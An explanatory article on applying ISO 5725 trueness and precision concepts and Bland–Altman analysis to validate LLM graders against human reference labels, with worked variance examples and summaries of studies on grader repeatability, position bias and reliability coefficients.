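# Validating AI graders against reference labels with ISO 5725 and Bland–Altman analysis

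## AI graders, reference labels and the difference between calibration and comparison

An AI grader, also called an autograder or LLM (large language model) judge, is a language model that assigns a score or a verdict to an answer. The answer may be another model's output or a person's work, such as a student's essay. AI graders now do much of the marking in AI evaluation because they are cheaper and faster than people, and because no answer key can settle whether a medical explanation or a legal summary is good.

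Before relying on an AI grader, developers usually have people and the grader mark the same sample of answers, then compute how closely the two sets of marks agree. The people's marks are the reference labels, commonly called "gold labels", and the answers with both marks form the validation set. If the agreement is high, developers tend to describe the grader as validated.

Laboratories and hospitals have long faced a similar problem with new instruments, and two of their tools can also be used for AI graders. ISO 5725 splits the accuracy of a measurement method into trueness and precision. Bland–Altman analysis, from clinical medicine, examines the differences between two methods that measure the same thing. Both require developers to decide whether to treat the reference as the true value or as another measurement with its own error, a decision they can skip if they report only the percentage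 of agreement.

### What a grader does

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines an LLM judge as a language model that receives criteria or a rubric in its prompt and applies them to another model's output. Suppose a model answers "Why does ice float?" with "Ice floats because it is lighter than water." The grader's prompt contains the question, the answer and a rubric: two points for stating that ice is less dense than liquid water, two for explaining that water expands as it freezes, and one for clear wording. The grader might return a score of 2 out of 5, with one point for "lighter", none for expansion and one for clarity. A stricter grader would give "lighter" no points, for a total of 1, and a more lenient one would give it two, for a total of 3. The rubric does not specify which score is right.

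HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, works this way on a large scale. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), GPT-4.1 checks whether a response meets each criterion that physicians wrote for that conversation, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench* lists 5,000 conversations, more than 48,000 criteria and a separate task for evaluating the grader.

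Some AI graders return a number from 0 to 100, others a rating from 1 to 5 or a pass/fail verdict. A grader can also compare two answers and name the better one. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used three possible verdicts, A, B and tie, and had each grader judge every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, the pair counted as a tie.

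The form of a grader's output limits what it can show. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 distinct values, so two comparable answers to the same prompt received identical scores about two-thirds of the time. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking the same model which answer was better cut the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. The form also affects how directly ISO 5725 applies. The current first part of the standard, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (ISO, 2023), covers only methods that yield a single value on a continuous scale. A score from 0 to 100 comes close to that. Pass/fail verdicts and preferences need other statistics, though the underlying ideas still apply.

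In *Dear Algo*, a Meta paper on steering social media feeds with written requests, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a validation applies to the whole grader configuration: the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, sampling settings and pass threshold. Changing any of these can change the scores. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* compared five ways of setting up the grading task, using five models and four expert-graded benchmarks. Giving the model a single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points on a normalized scale, and did so more consistently than the more complex methods.

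### Where reference labels come from

The cheapest reference label is one person's opinion. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of them as a check. Han and Kim's reference labels have even less support, because each is a single user's vote. They come from 4,000 "battles" on Chatbot Arena, a website where a user puts a request to two anonymous models and votes for the better response.

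Some projects average a panel's ratings instead. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts rated each of 72 research reports from 1 to 10, and the mean of their ratings was the reference. Averaging reduces the effect of each rater's quirks, but it hides disagreement, since ratings of 5, 7 and 9 have the same mean as three ratings of 7.

An adjudicated consensus adds a procedure for settling disputes. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, at least two annotators judged each of 300 answers correct or incorrect, and a third stepped in where needed. Wang and colleagues collected 900 blinded ratings for 300 pairs of a request and a post. The raters were unanimous on only 118 pairs, a further rater decided 178, and the team excluded the remaining four for lack of evidence. About 60% of the final labels therefore rest on one additional person's decision, so the word "consensus" overstates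 how much the raters agreed.

Researchers can also write answers for which the right verdict is known in advance. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), on monitoring whether AI systems comply with regulation, uses 49 prompts and responses written around violation patterns that official bodies recognise, each with its expected answers. Questions with a short, fixed answer also provide a known verdict, because a program can compare the response with the key. These are the most dependable references available, but they cover only the kinds of answer that someone can construct or check against a key, and graders are mostly used on other kinds.

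### Accuracy, trueness and precision

Suppose an answer's true score is 60 out of 100, meaning the score it would get if the grading standard were applied without error. Three graders each mark the answer five times.

| Grader | Five scores for the same answer | Average | Average minus true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71, 70, 69, 70, 70 | 70 | +10 |
| B | 48, 71, 60, 66, 55 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 61, 59, 60, 61, 59 | 60 | 0 |

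Grader A's scores lie close together, so it is precise, but their average is ten points too high, so its trueness is poor. That systematic difference is its bias. Grader B's average is right, so its trueness is good, but any one of its scores may be off by ten points or more, so its precision is poor. Grader C has good trueness and good precision. In ISO 5725, accuracy covers both, so only C is accurate. ISO notes that "accuracy" once meant only what "trueness" means now, and many writers still use it that way.

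Repeated grading can reveal B's weakness without a reference label, but finding A's weakness requires comparing its scores with the true score or a substitute for it. *Who judges the judges?* gives the extreme case of a grader that marks every response as compliant, which is "perfectly reliable and entirely invalid".

AI papers often use "precision" and "accuracy" in different senses from ISO 5725. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 94.4%, which is the share of the items accepted by their grader that people also judged relevant. *AMA-Bench* reports an accuracy of 92.67%, which is the share of verdicts that matched the human label, and neither figure separates bias from scatter.

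### Calibration or comparison

The true score of 60 in the table was an assumption. In practice someone has to supply that score, and what a validation can establish depends on how they obtained it. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) distinguishes calibration from comparison. In a calibration, the investigator applies a new method to known quantities and compares the results with the true values, or with measurements from a highly accurate method. In a comparison, the investigator compares a new method with an established one, and neither gives "an unequivocally correct measurement". The paper's examples are blood pressure and the volume of blood the heart pumps per beat, which clinicians often have to estimate indirectly.

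A little algebra shows what is at stake. Write the grader's score as the true score plus the grader's error, and the reference label as the true score plus the label's error. Subtracting one from the other removes the true score:

grader's score − reference label = grader's error − label's error

In a calibration, the label's error is close to zero, so the difference between the grader's score and the label is almost entirely the grader's error. In a comparison, the difference could come from errors in either or both. If a grader gives 8 and a person gives 6, the grader may be two points too high, the person two points too low, or each may be off by one. If both are two points too high, the difference is zero even though both scores are wrong.

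Calibration and comparison also support different actions. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, which CF Metrologie's *What is a calibration?* quotes, describes calibration as first relating an instrument's readings to the values of measurement standards, then using that relation to turn later readings into results. If calibration shows that a grader scores ten points too high, its users can subtract ten points from later scores. A comparison can show only that the differences between two methods are too small to matter in practice, so that the new method can replace the old one, with whatever faults the old one had. Bland and Altman devised their limits of agreement, a range that should contain about 95% of the differences, for that decision. They also warn that when the old method is the more variable of the two, even a perfect new method will not agree with it.

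Validating an AI grader against human labels is usually a comparison, but practitioners call it calibration. Anthropic describes how the video-editing company Descript moved from manual grading to AI graders with "periodic human calibration", and Wang and colleagues use the heading "Blinded Human Calibration" for their audit. The word suggests that the human labels are known to be correct, when their correctness is in doubt.

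*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports that, on one label, the AI grader's agreement with the expert was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The expert's agreement with a second expert was 0.54. The grader was therefore about as close to the expert as the second expert was, though the two figures come from samples of different sizes. We can't tell from these figures which of the three was right, or how often.

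*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, comes closer to calibration. On 128,613 responses to closed questions, the AI grader's verdict matched an automatic comparison with the known answer 97.9% of the time. The automatic check fails on synonyms and formatting, and when a person reviewed 150 of the disagreements, the grader was right in 91.3% of them. The study puts the grader's error on these questions at 0.18%, but this counts only disagreements and so leaves out cases where the grader and the automatic check made the same mistake. For free-form answers, the only reference was a single annotator without medical training, so that part of the study is a comparison rather than a calibration.

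Whether a study counts as calibration depends partly on what the score is supposed to measure. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared AI graders with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. They treat the workers' ratings as the target of the measurement and assume no objective truth behind them. If the score is supposed to measure what share of the responses experienced workers would accept, a large enough sample of workers measures that share directly, with a sampling error that can be estimated. But if it is supposed to measure whether a legal summary is correct, the workers' ratings are a fallible method, as the AI grader's are. Unless a validation report states what the score is supposed to measure, readers cannot tell whether a disagreement between the grader and the workers is an error or a difference of opinion.

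### Four uses of a grader

People use graders to score single answers, estimate a system's average score, rank systems, and select answers, either for immediate use or as a training signal. Showing that a grader does one of these well may be weak evidence that it does another well. Lyu and Thompson give the example of a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 is good enough to use. A grader that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ranks them in the same order but accepts none of them, while the worker accepts three.

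Relying on **single scores** requires the most from a grader, because each score contains both bias and scatter, and averaging cannot cancel either. Lyu and Thompson's graders, even after statistical correction, produced scores that explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of the unexplained variation is surely noise in the workers' ratings, since each response had only one rating.

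In a system's average score, random errors largely cancel over many answers, so bias becomes the main concern. Lyu and Thompson's 33 grader configurations rated between 3.0% and 97.9% of responses acceptable, compared with 61.1% for the workers. This share can be wrong even when the average bias is small. One configuration scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average, but its share of acceptable responses was 17.3 percentage points too high because its scores bunched near the pass mark.

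A bias that affects all systems equally does not change their ranking. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, switching to a second grader raised scores by four to fifteen points but did not reverse any significant comparison. Han and Kim found less stability. Their five graders ranked nine systems, and the rank correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order) ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. A tau of 0.89 means that two of the 36 pairs of systems are in the wrong order, and 0.17 means that 15 are. Even the graders with the highest correlations agreed only weakly with individual votes, with kappas of about 0.3 or less, so a grader can rank systems well while agreeing poorly on single verdicts. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) adds that a high correlation is easier to reach when the systems differ widely,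 and that a grader with a high correlation may still be unable to separate the best few.

Selecting the best of several answers to a prompt requires a grader that can tell those answers apart. Landesberg's grader had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across 5,000 prompts, which many teams would accept. Most of that correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing the highest-scored of four answers achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Training on a grader's scores also depends on telling apart answers to the same prompt, but Landesberg did not test training.

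### How measurement science entered AI evaluation

In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) applied metrology, the science of measurement, to the datasets that researchers use to test AI systems. They proposed treating these datasets as measuring instruments and reporting their precision. Their example, WordSim-353, contains 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Only a pair such as "tiger" and "tiger" has an obvious true value. For the rest, they argued, using the raters' mean or majority as the true value is "not metrologically valid". The ratings of a typical pair had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and once they accounted for this scatter, the dataset could not separate four published systems that earlier work had ranked. When they collected new ratings, the similarity of "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19.

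Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, applied the definitions of repeatability and reproducibility from the metrologists' vocabulary to language technology. She compared two series of measurements. Staff at the British Museum had weighed an ancient neck ring seven times over 30 years, with results from 87.2 to 92 grams, and a cleaning in 1991 explained most of the difference. Five research teams had measured the performance of one program that grades language learners' essays, and their eight results ranged from 0.680 to 0.732. Belz observed that people in both fields expected repeated measurements to agree and seldom recorded the conditions well enough to find out why they did not.

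Later work on AI graders also uses methods from the social sciences. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model from educational testing to check a grader's consistency before comparing its grades with people's. *LLJ Cards* (2026) draws on political scientists' methods for measuring abstract concepts such as democracy.

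## How much scores vary when the same answer is graded again (precision)

Grader B, in the earlier table, gave one answer five scores between 48 and 71. ISO 5725 handles this kind of scatter with a model of several laboratories measuring the same material:

y = m + B + e

Here y is a single result. The general mean, m, is the average that all the laboratories together would reach over very many measurements of that material. The laboratory component of bias, B, is the difference between one laboratory's long-run average and m. The last term, e, is the random error in one measurement, which varies even when nothing in the laboratory changes. ISO defines B relative to m, not the true value, so every laboratory could have a B near zero while all of them were wrong. Trueness describes how close m is to the true value.

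The variance of e is the repeatability variance, σ_r², and the variance of B across laboratories is the between-laboratory variance, σ_L². If B and e are independent, their variances add up to the reproducibility variance:

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

The standard deviation σ_r describes the scatter when one laboratory repeats a measurement, and σ_R describes the scatter when each result comes from a different laboratory. ISO calls these the two extremes of precision. Intermediate precision falls between them and applies when only some conditions change, such as the date.

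Two results can differ through scatter alone. If they are independent, their difference has twice the variance of a single result, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, 95% of differences lie within 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, standard deviations of a single result. This limit is 2.8σ_r for two results from one laboratory and 2.8σ_R for one result from each of two laboratories. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on how large a benchmark needs to be, uses the same factor to find the smallest gap between two AI systems that a benchmark can detect.

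### A worked example

Suppose three grader configurations each grade one answer four times, out of 100.

| Configuration | Four scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 72, 71, 71 | 71 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 78, 80, 79, 79 | 79 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 74, 76, 75, 75 | 75 | 0.67 |

The average of the three variances estimates the repeatability variance. It is 0.67, so the repeatability standard deviation, s_r, is 0.82 points. (The letter s marks an estimate from data, σ the unknown true quantity.)

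The three averages have a variance of 16. A little of that is random error, because each average is based on only four scores, so we subtract a quarter of 0.67 to get s_L² = 15.8. Adding the full 0.67 to this gives s_R² = 16.5 and s_R = 4.1 points.

Repeat gradings by one configuration should therefore differ by up to 2.3 points, and gradings by different configurations by up to 11.4. With a pass mark of 73, configuration 1 fails the answer all four times, while configurations 2 and 3 pass it every time. A developer who repeated the grading with only one configuration would not see this disagreement.

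The 11.4 is a rough figure because three configurations are too few to estimate precisely how much configurations differ in general. Under the same normal assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of their averages runs from about 2 to about 25 points.

### What counts as a laboratory

For an AI grader, the test item is the answer together with its question. Text fits the ISO model better in one respect than materials such as soil, whose portions may differ, because copies of a text are identical. A grader also retains nothing from earlier gradings, which helps make the results independent. An exception is a service that stores its responses and returns the stored one when it receives the same request again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, turned off this caching before re-running their graders.

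The grader configuration takes the place of the laboratory. The operator has no clear counterpart. The person who writes the prompt comes closest but takes no part in the grading, and the small variations a technician would introduce come instead from the model's random sampling of words.

Treating a new prompt as a new laboratory is a choice. Two prompts that word the same rubric differently are like two laboratories following the same written procedure, and the difference between them belongs in B. A prompt that changes the rubric is closer to a different measurement method.

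Analysts also have to decide whether to treat the configurations as a sample. The reproducibility variance describes laboratories in general only if those in the study represent a wider population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompt wordings as such a sample but models and temperatures as fixed choices, because there is no meaningful population of them to draw from. On that view, an s_L from three hand-picked models describes only those three. For a team that always uses one configuration, B is a constant error and part of that grader's bias.

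Repeatability also requires a short interval between measurements, and a hosted model can change or become unavailable between two gradings. A provider withdrew one of the twelve graders partway through the study reported in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026). In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays an average of 133 points lower than version 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale.

### Repeating the same grading

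Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight graders three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured each grader's self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means identical verdicts and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. On SummaC, where the grader decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the grader picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, in the same order. Even Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

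Yagubyan (2026) found in *The Coin Flip Judge* that unstable verdicts were concentrated in some of the questions. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the grader's own majority verdict, averaged 13.6%. The median across questions was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, but eight questions per grader exceeded 20% and one reached 56%. On a question with a flip rate of 20% and no ties, two runs disagree 32% of the time.

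These flip rates reflect response order as well as repeatability, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses between repeats. A grader that favours whichever response comes first will change its verdict when the order changes, even if its grading involves no randomness. The pairs were also deliberately close in quality, so flips should be rarer where one response is clearly better.

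Each grader also scored every response 50 times from 1 to 10, without any shuffling. The standard deviation of repeat scores was about 0.6 points, so two gradings of the same response should differ by less than about 1.7 points 95% of the time. The average gap between the two responses in a pair was only 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other. If each response is graded once and they score 8 and 9, that does not show that the second is better.

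Averages over many answers vary much less. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded 200 responses per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones. Neighbouring models in the ranking typically differed by about the width of those intervals, so their order could change between runs.

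### Temperature zero

Much of this scatter comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next word or part of a word. At temperature zero the model always chooses the most probable one, so the same input should produce the same output. But small numerical differences in how a provider's computers process requests can still change a verdict. Norman and colleagues ran all their graders at temperature zero and repeated the run three to five times for 16 of them. Average test–retest reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers.

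In Yagubyan's study, setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical differences of this kind. But if the order of the responses still varied, a preference for one position would also explain them. One question kept a flip rate of 50%, as would happen if the grader always chose the first response.

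Setting the temperature to zero can remove the scatter in a grader's scores and still leave them wrong. Suppose an answer's true score is 5, and a grader with sampling on gives it a 7 on 60% of runs and a 4 on the other 40%. Its average score is 5.8, and its repeatability standard deviation is about 1.5. At temperature zero, if 7 is the most probable output, the grader returns 7 every time. The standard deviation falls to zero, but the bias (the average score minus the true score) grows from 0.8 to 2 points. The grader still assigns probability to both 4 and 7, but repeated runs no longer show it.

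Haldar and Hockenmaier compared both settings with human labels on SummaC. With sampling off, the three graders' balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) was 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%. Single runs with sampling on averaged 59.1%, 69.8% and 79.4%, little different given how much the runs varied. A majority vote over three sampled runs did better, at 61.4%, 72.3% and 80.6%. Voting over sampled runs therefore seems to use some information that is lost at temperature zero, though the gain is between one and three points.

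Sunkavalli found that the sampling temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeat gradings, depending on the grader. Setting it to zero changed the graders' average scores by at most 9 points out of 1,000, so the much larger differences between graders remained.

A grader can repeat the same error each time it grades an answer. The clearest case is Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest test–retest reliability in the study by Norman and colleagues, at 0.992, but also the largest position bias of the 21 graders. Over pairs shown in both orders, an unbiased grader would choose the first response half the time, and Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from that. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

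### Errors that repeat on the same answer

Position bias affects many answers at once. A grader can also misjudge one answer the same way every time, for example by overlooking a correct point because the wording is unusual. Averaging a hundred gradings of that answer does not remove the mistake, and close agreement among them does not show that the score is correct.

Separating such errors from a grader's general severity requires many answers, several graders and repeat gradings. B then splits into a part that is the same for every answer and an interaction, which is specific to one grader on one answer. Without repeats, the interaction can't be distinguished from random error, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* has each grader score everything three times.

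Sunkavalli's study comes closest to an interlaboratory experiment. Twelve models each graded 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays three times at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study's estimates of the variance the graders introduced appear below, with their square roots added.

| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| General severity of the grader | 4,048 | 64 |
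| Grader's reaction to the essay topic | 245 | 16 |
| Grader's reaction to the particular essay | 3,471 | 59 |
| Repeat grading | 1,877 | 43 |

In ISO's terms, s_r is 43 points, and the four variances together give an s_R of 98. Two gradings of an essay by the same model can therefore differ by about 120 points, and gradings by two different models by about 275.

The table also shows how much averaging helps. If one model grades an essay three times, only the last variance shrinks, and the standard deviation of the average is 92 points instead of 98. Unlimited repeats would reduce it to 88. Grading once with each of three models takes the same number of calls but reduces it to 57, because differences in the models' severity and in their reactions to the essay also partly cancel. These standard deviations measure distance from the average of all such graders, not from the true score, so averaging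 across models doesn't remove an error that they all share.

Messing found a similar pattern in safety verdicts. Three models judged 141 request-response pairs as safe or unsafe, under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination, for a total of 50,760 verdicts. The interaction between grader and item made up 43.9% of the total variance. The graders largely agreed on how many responses were safe but disagreed about which ones. Prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Five more repeats would have reduced the variance of the estimated safe rate by less than 0.1%, whereas using a single grader would have more than doubled it.

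The 43.9% figure is specific to that set of items and that method of analysis. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", most items were unanimous, and a few borderline items produced nearly all the disagreement. When the analysis used a statistical model designed for yes/no outcomes, the interaction was 87%, and it was the largest component under both methods.

Grading more answers does not reduce the error from every interaction. If a grader consistently favours one of the AI systems it compares, that preference affects its grading of every answer from that system, and a longer test only measures the preference more exactly. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that only adding graders reduces this part of the error.

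### Changing the prompt

Messing's small figure for prompt wording is probably too low for prompts in general, because a language model wrote the alternative wordings as close paraphrases of one instruction. Messing calls the estimate a lower bound. Yagubyan tested two prompts with the same meaning but different structures on ten of the closely matched pairs, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Replacing one model with the other changed it on 7 of 29 questions. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the graders' order from most to least severe stayed largely the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed much more in English (0.56).

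*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* made even smaller changes. It introduced typos into five words of the prompt, added three line breaks, or replaced five words with synonyms, and ran seven graders at temperature zero. Its consistency measure uses an estimate of each answer's underlying quality to calculate, as a percentage, how much the spread of quality among answers with the same rating varies between prompt versions. The paper treats 10% or less as acceptable. The figure was usually below 30% for text and ranged from 16% to 132% for images. No grader met the standard on every criterion.

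Longer instructions helped some graders. When GPT-4o graded the naturalness of a dialogue, the figure fell from 28% to 10% with a more detailed prompt, and to 1% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. For GPT-4o-mini, the same two changes raised it from 11% to 21% and then to 47%. A prompt that helps one model may therefore hurt a smaller model from the same family. The percentages do not measure how many points a score would move after a typing error, which anyone using a pass mark needs to know.

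### Standard deviations and reliability ratios

Many studies summarise precision as a reliability coefficient, a number that usually lies between 0 and 1. In its basic form it is a ratio:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

The variance of true scores depends on the answers, not the grader. If a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and the true scores have a standard deviation of 10, reliability is 100 ÷ 109, or 0.92. On a set of more similar answers, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3, reliability falls to 9 ÷ 18, or 0.50, even though the grader is just as precise.

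Yagubyan reports coefficients of 0.58 and 0.77 for repeat scores and describes them as "poor to moderate". Nearly all the responses were excellent, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so their true scores varied little, which lowers the coefficient. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same scatter of 0.6 points in repeat scores would give a coefficient of about 0.92.

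Repeat scores can differ widely even when the coefficient is high. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the twelve graders had a coefficient of at least 0.80 for a single grading, which many researchers regard as good. Yet with the typical repeat scatter, two gradings of the same essay can differ by about 120 points out of 1,000.

A standard deviation in score units can be used directly in decisions, such as how close to the pass mark an answer must be before someone grades it again. But a low value can be misleading, because a grader that gives every answer the same score has a standard deviation of zero, and scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary. Anyone ranking answers also needs to know whether the scatter is small compared with the differences between answers, which the ratio expresses. Reporting the standard deviation of repeat gradings next to the spread of scores across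 answers serves both purposes, since readers can then calculate the ratio.

### Zhu's test with error-free verdicts

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested how much one can learn about a grader from a reliability coefficient by computing it for a scorer that makes no mistakes. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Every answer contained a random selection of the claims on its list, and a plausible but different sentence on the same subject often replaced a missing claim. The correct verdict on each claim was therefore known without human labelling.

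Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided whether each claim was present. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and 85 of the 1,800 verdicts (4.72%) were wrong. Nearly all the errors were lenient. The grader accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with mentioning an expansion valve when the answer mentioned no valve.

The coefficient was KR-20, which psychologists devised for tests with right-or-wrong items:

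KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) ÷ s²)

K is the number of claims on the checklist, p is the share of answers that contain a given claim, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the claims occur independently, s² roughly equals the sum of the p(1 − p) terms, and KR-20 is close to zero. If some answers contain most of the claims and others very few, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises. The formula has no term for the grader and does not use the correct verdicts.

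KR-20 was 0.5223 on the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free verdicts. Since a perfect scorer would also get about 0.52, this figure does not measure the grader's reliability.

Zhu shows that the two KR-20 values nearly match partly by luck. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the grader's own error rates, KR-20 dropped to 0.470 on average. The grader's real errors clustered within particular answers, which made those answers' totals more extreme and raised KR-20. With usable answers to only 13 questions, the data also cannot rule out a true difference of about 0.05. The experiment shows that KR-20 cannot distinguish this grader from a perfect one, but not that errors leave KR-20 unchanged.

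In a simulation, Zhu held the grader's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in the share of claims they contained. KR-20 was 0.01 when all answers had the same expected share, and rose to 0.10, 0.32, 0.52 and 0.68 as the differences widened. The choice of answers alone therefore moved the coefficient across most of its usual range. Errors at realistic rates had less effect, since raising the error rate from zero to 5% on the most varied answers lowered KR-20 by 0.04. KR-20 was almost the same for a grader with 10% errors (0.451) and one with 20% errors (0.457) when the second graded more varied answers.

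Two other statistics that need no reference labels failed in a similar way, with slightly lower values for the error-free scorer than for the grader. With a pass mark of five claims, the grader's pass/fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the answers. But Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates how often such decisions are right, was 0.81 for the grader and 0.78 for the error-free scorer. It treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger pool and counts chance variation in which claims are sampled as error. The dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60 for the grader and 0.54 for the error-free scorer.

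Zhu applies the argument to a rule in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to be a grader. The study's own results give reason to doubt this rule. On whether a dialogue response was understandable, all seven graders had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53, which suggests a problem with the criterion or the responses more than with the models. On naturalness, replacing the three-point scale with a five-point one raised the graders' reliabilities from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95.

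Repeating the same prompt would not have solved the problem. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the grader returned identical scores on two runs, which makes the repeat reliability 1 no matter how many of the scores are wrong. Zhu proposes rewording the instruction several times while keeping the answers and checklists fixed, since even a grader with no random variation may give different scores when the wording changes. In simulated studies with three wordings, the variance estimates were correct on average, but estimates from single studies were far off, and their reliability coefficients ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99. Three wordings are too few for the same reason that three configurations were too few in the worked example.

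## Systematic error against an accepted reference value (trueness)

The three grader configurations in the worked example scored the same answer 71, 79 and 75 on average. To tell whether those scores are too high or too low, a developer needs a reference value to compare them with.

ISO defines bias as the expectation of the results, meaning the average over very many of them, minus the true value. In practice the accepted reference value replaces the true value. The average over all laboratories that use a method gives the bias of the measurement method, written δ. The average for one laboratory gives that laboratory's bias, Δ. The difference between them is B, the laboratory component in the earlier model:

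Δ = δ + B

Suppose the accepted reference value for the answer is 70. The three configurations' scores average 75, so the estimated method bias is 5 points. Configuration 2's scores average 79, so its bias is 9 points, the sum of the 5-point method bias and a B of 4. A team that uses only configuration 2 needs to know its 9-point bias. Someone who wants to know whether language models in general are too generous with this rubric needs the method bias, and has to test many configurations to estimate it well.

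ISO notes that bias in chemical analysis can arise when a method fails to extract all of an element from a sample, or when another element interferes. A grader can likewise miss correct points, or give an answer a higher accuracy score because it is long. Part 4 of the standard (ISO, 2020) excludes measurements in which the level of one property affects the bias in another. If length raises a grader's accuracy scores, a single estimate of its bias applies only to answers of similar length to those in the experiment. ISO also says that an estimate of one laboratory's bias applies only to the time of the experiment and the levels tested, and calls for regular retesting.

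### Sources of an accepted reference value

Part 4 applies only if the experimenters can establish an accepted reference value. ISO's definition allows four sources for this value, but the fourth only when the other three are unavailable.

| Source in ISO's definition | Nearest counterpart among gold labels |
|---|---|
| Scientific theory | Answers written to contain known errors, and questions with a provable answer |
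| Experimental work by a national or international organisation, which assigns or certifies the value | Almost none; an official answer key comes closest |
| Consensus from collaborative experiments under a scientific or engineering group | Verdicts that a panel has discussed or adjudicated |
| Mean of a specified population of measurements | Average rating of a panel |

Zhu's constructed answers have the strongest kind of reference. Official answers are a weaker reference than they seem, because people may still have to judge whether an AI answer matches them. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to legal questions, two people compared each AI answer with the question's official answer and agreed well on whether they matched (kappa = 0.88).

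The adjudicated verdicts in *AMA-Bench* resemble a consensus value, though two annotators and a tie-breaker fall well short of a collaborative experiment. For panel averages, such as the three-expert means in *DRBench Pro*, ISO's definition requires a specified population, and three colleagues whom a developer happened to ask do not represent one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, come closer to the definition by recruiting a representative sample online and averaging 10 ratings per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. Their reference value for toxicity therefore estimates how toxic that population finds a sentence on average.

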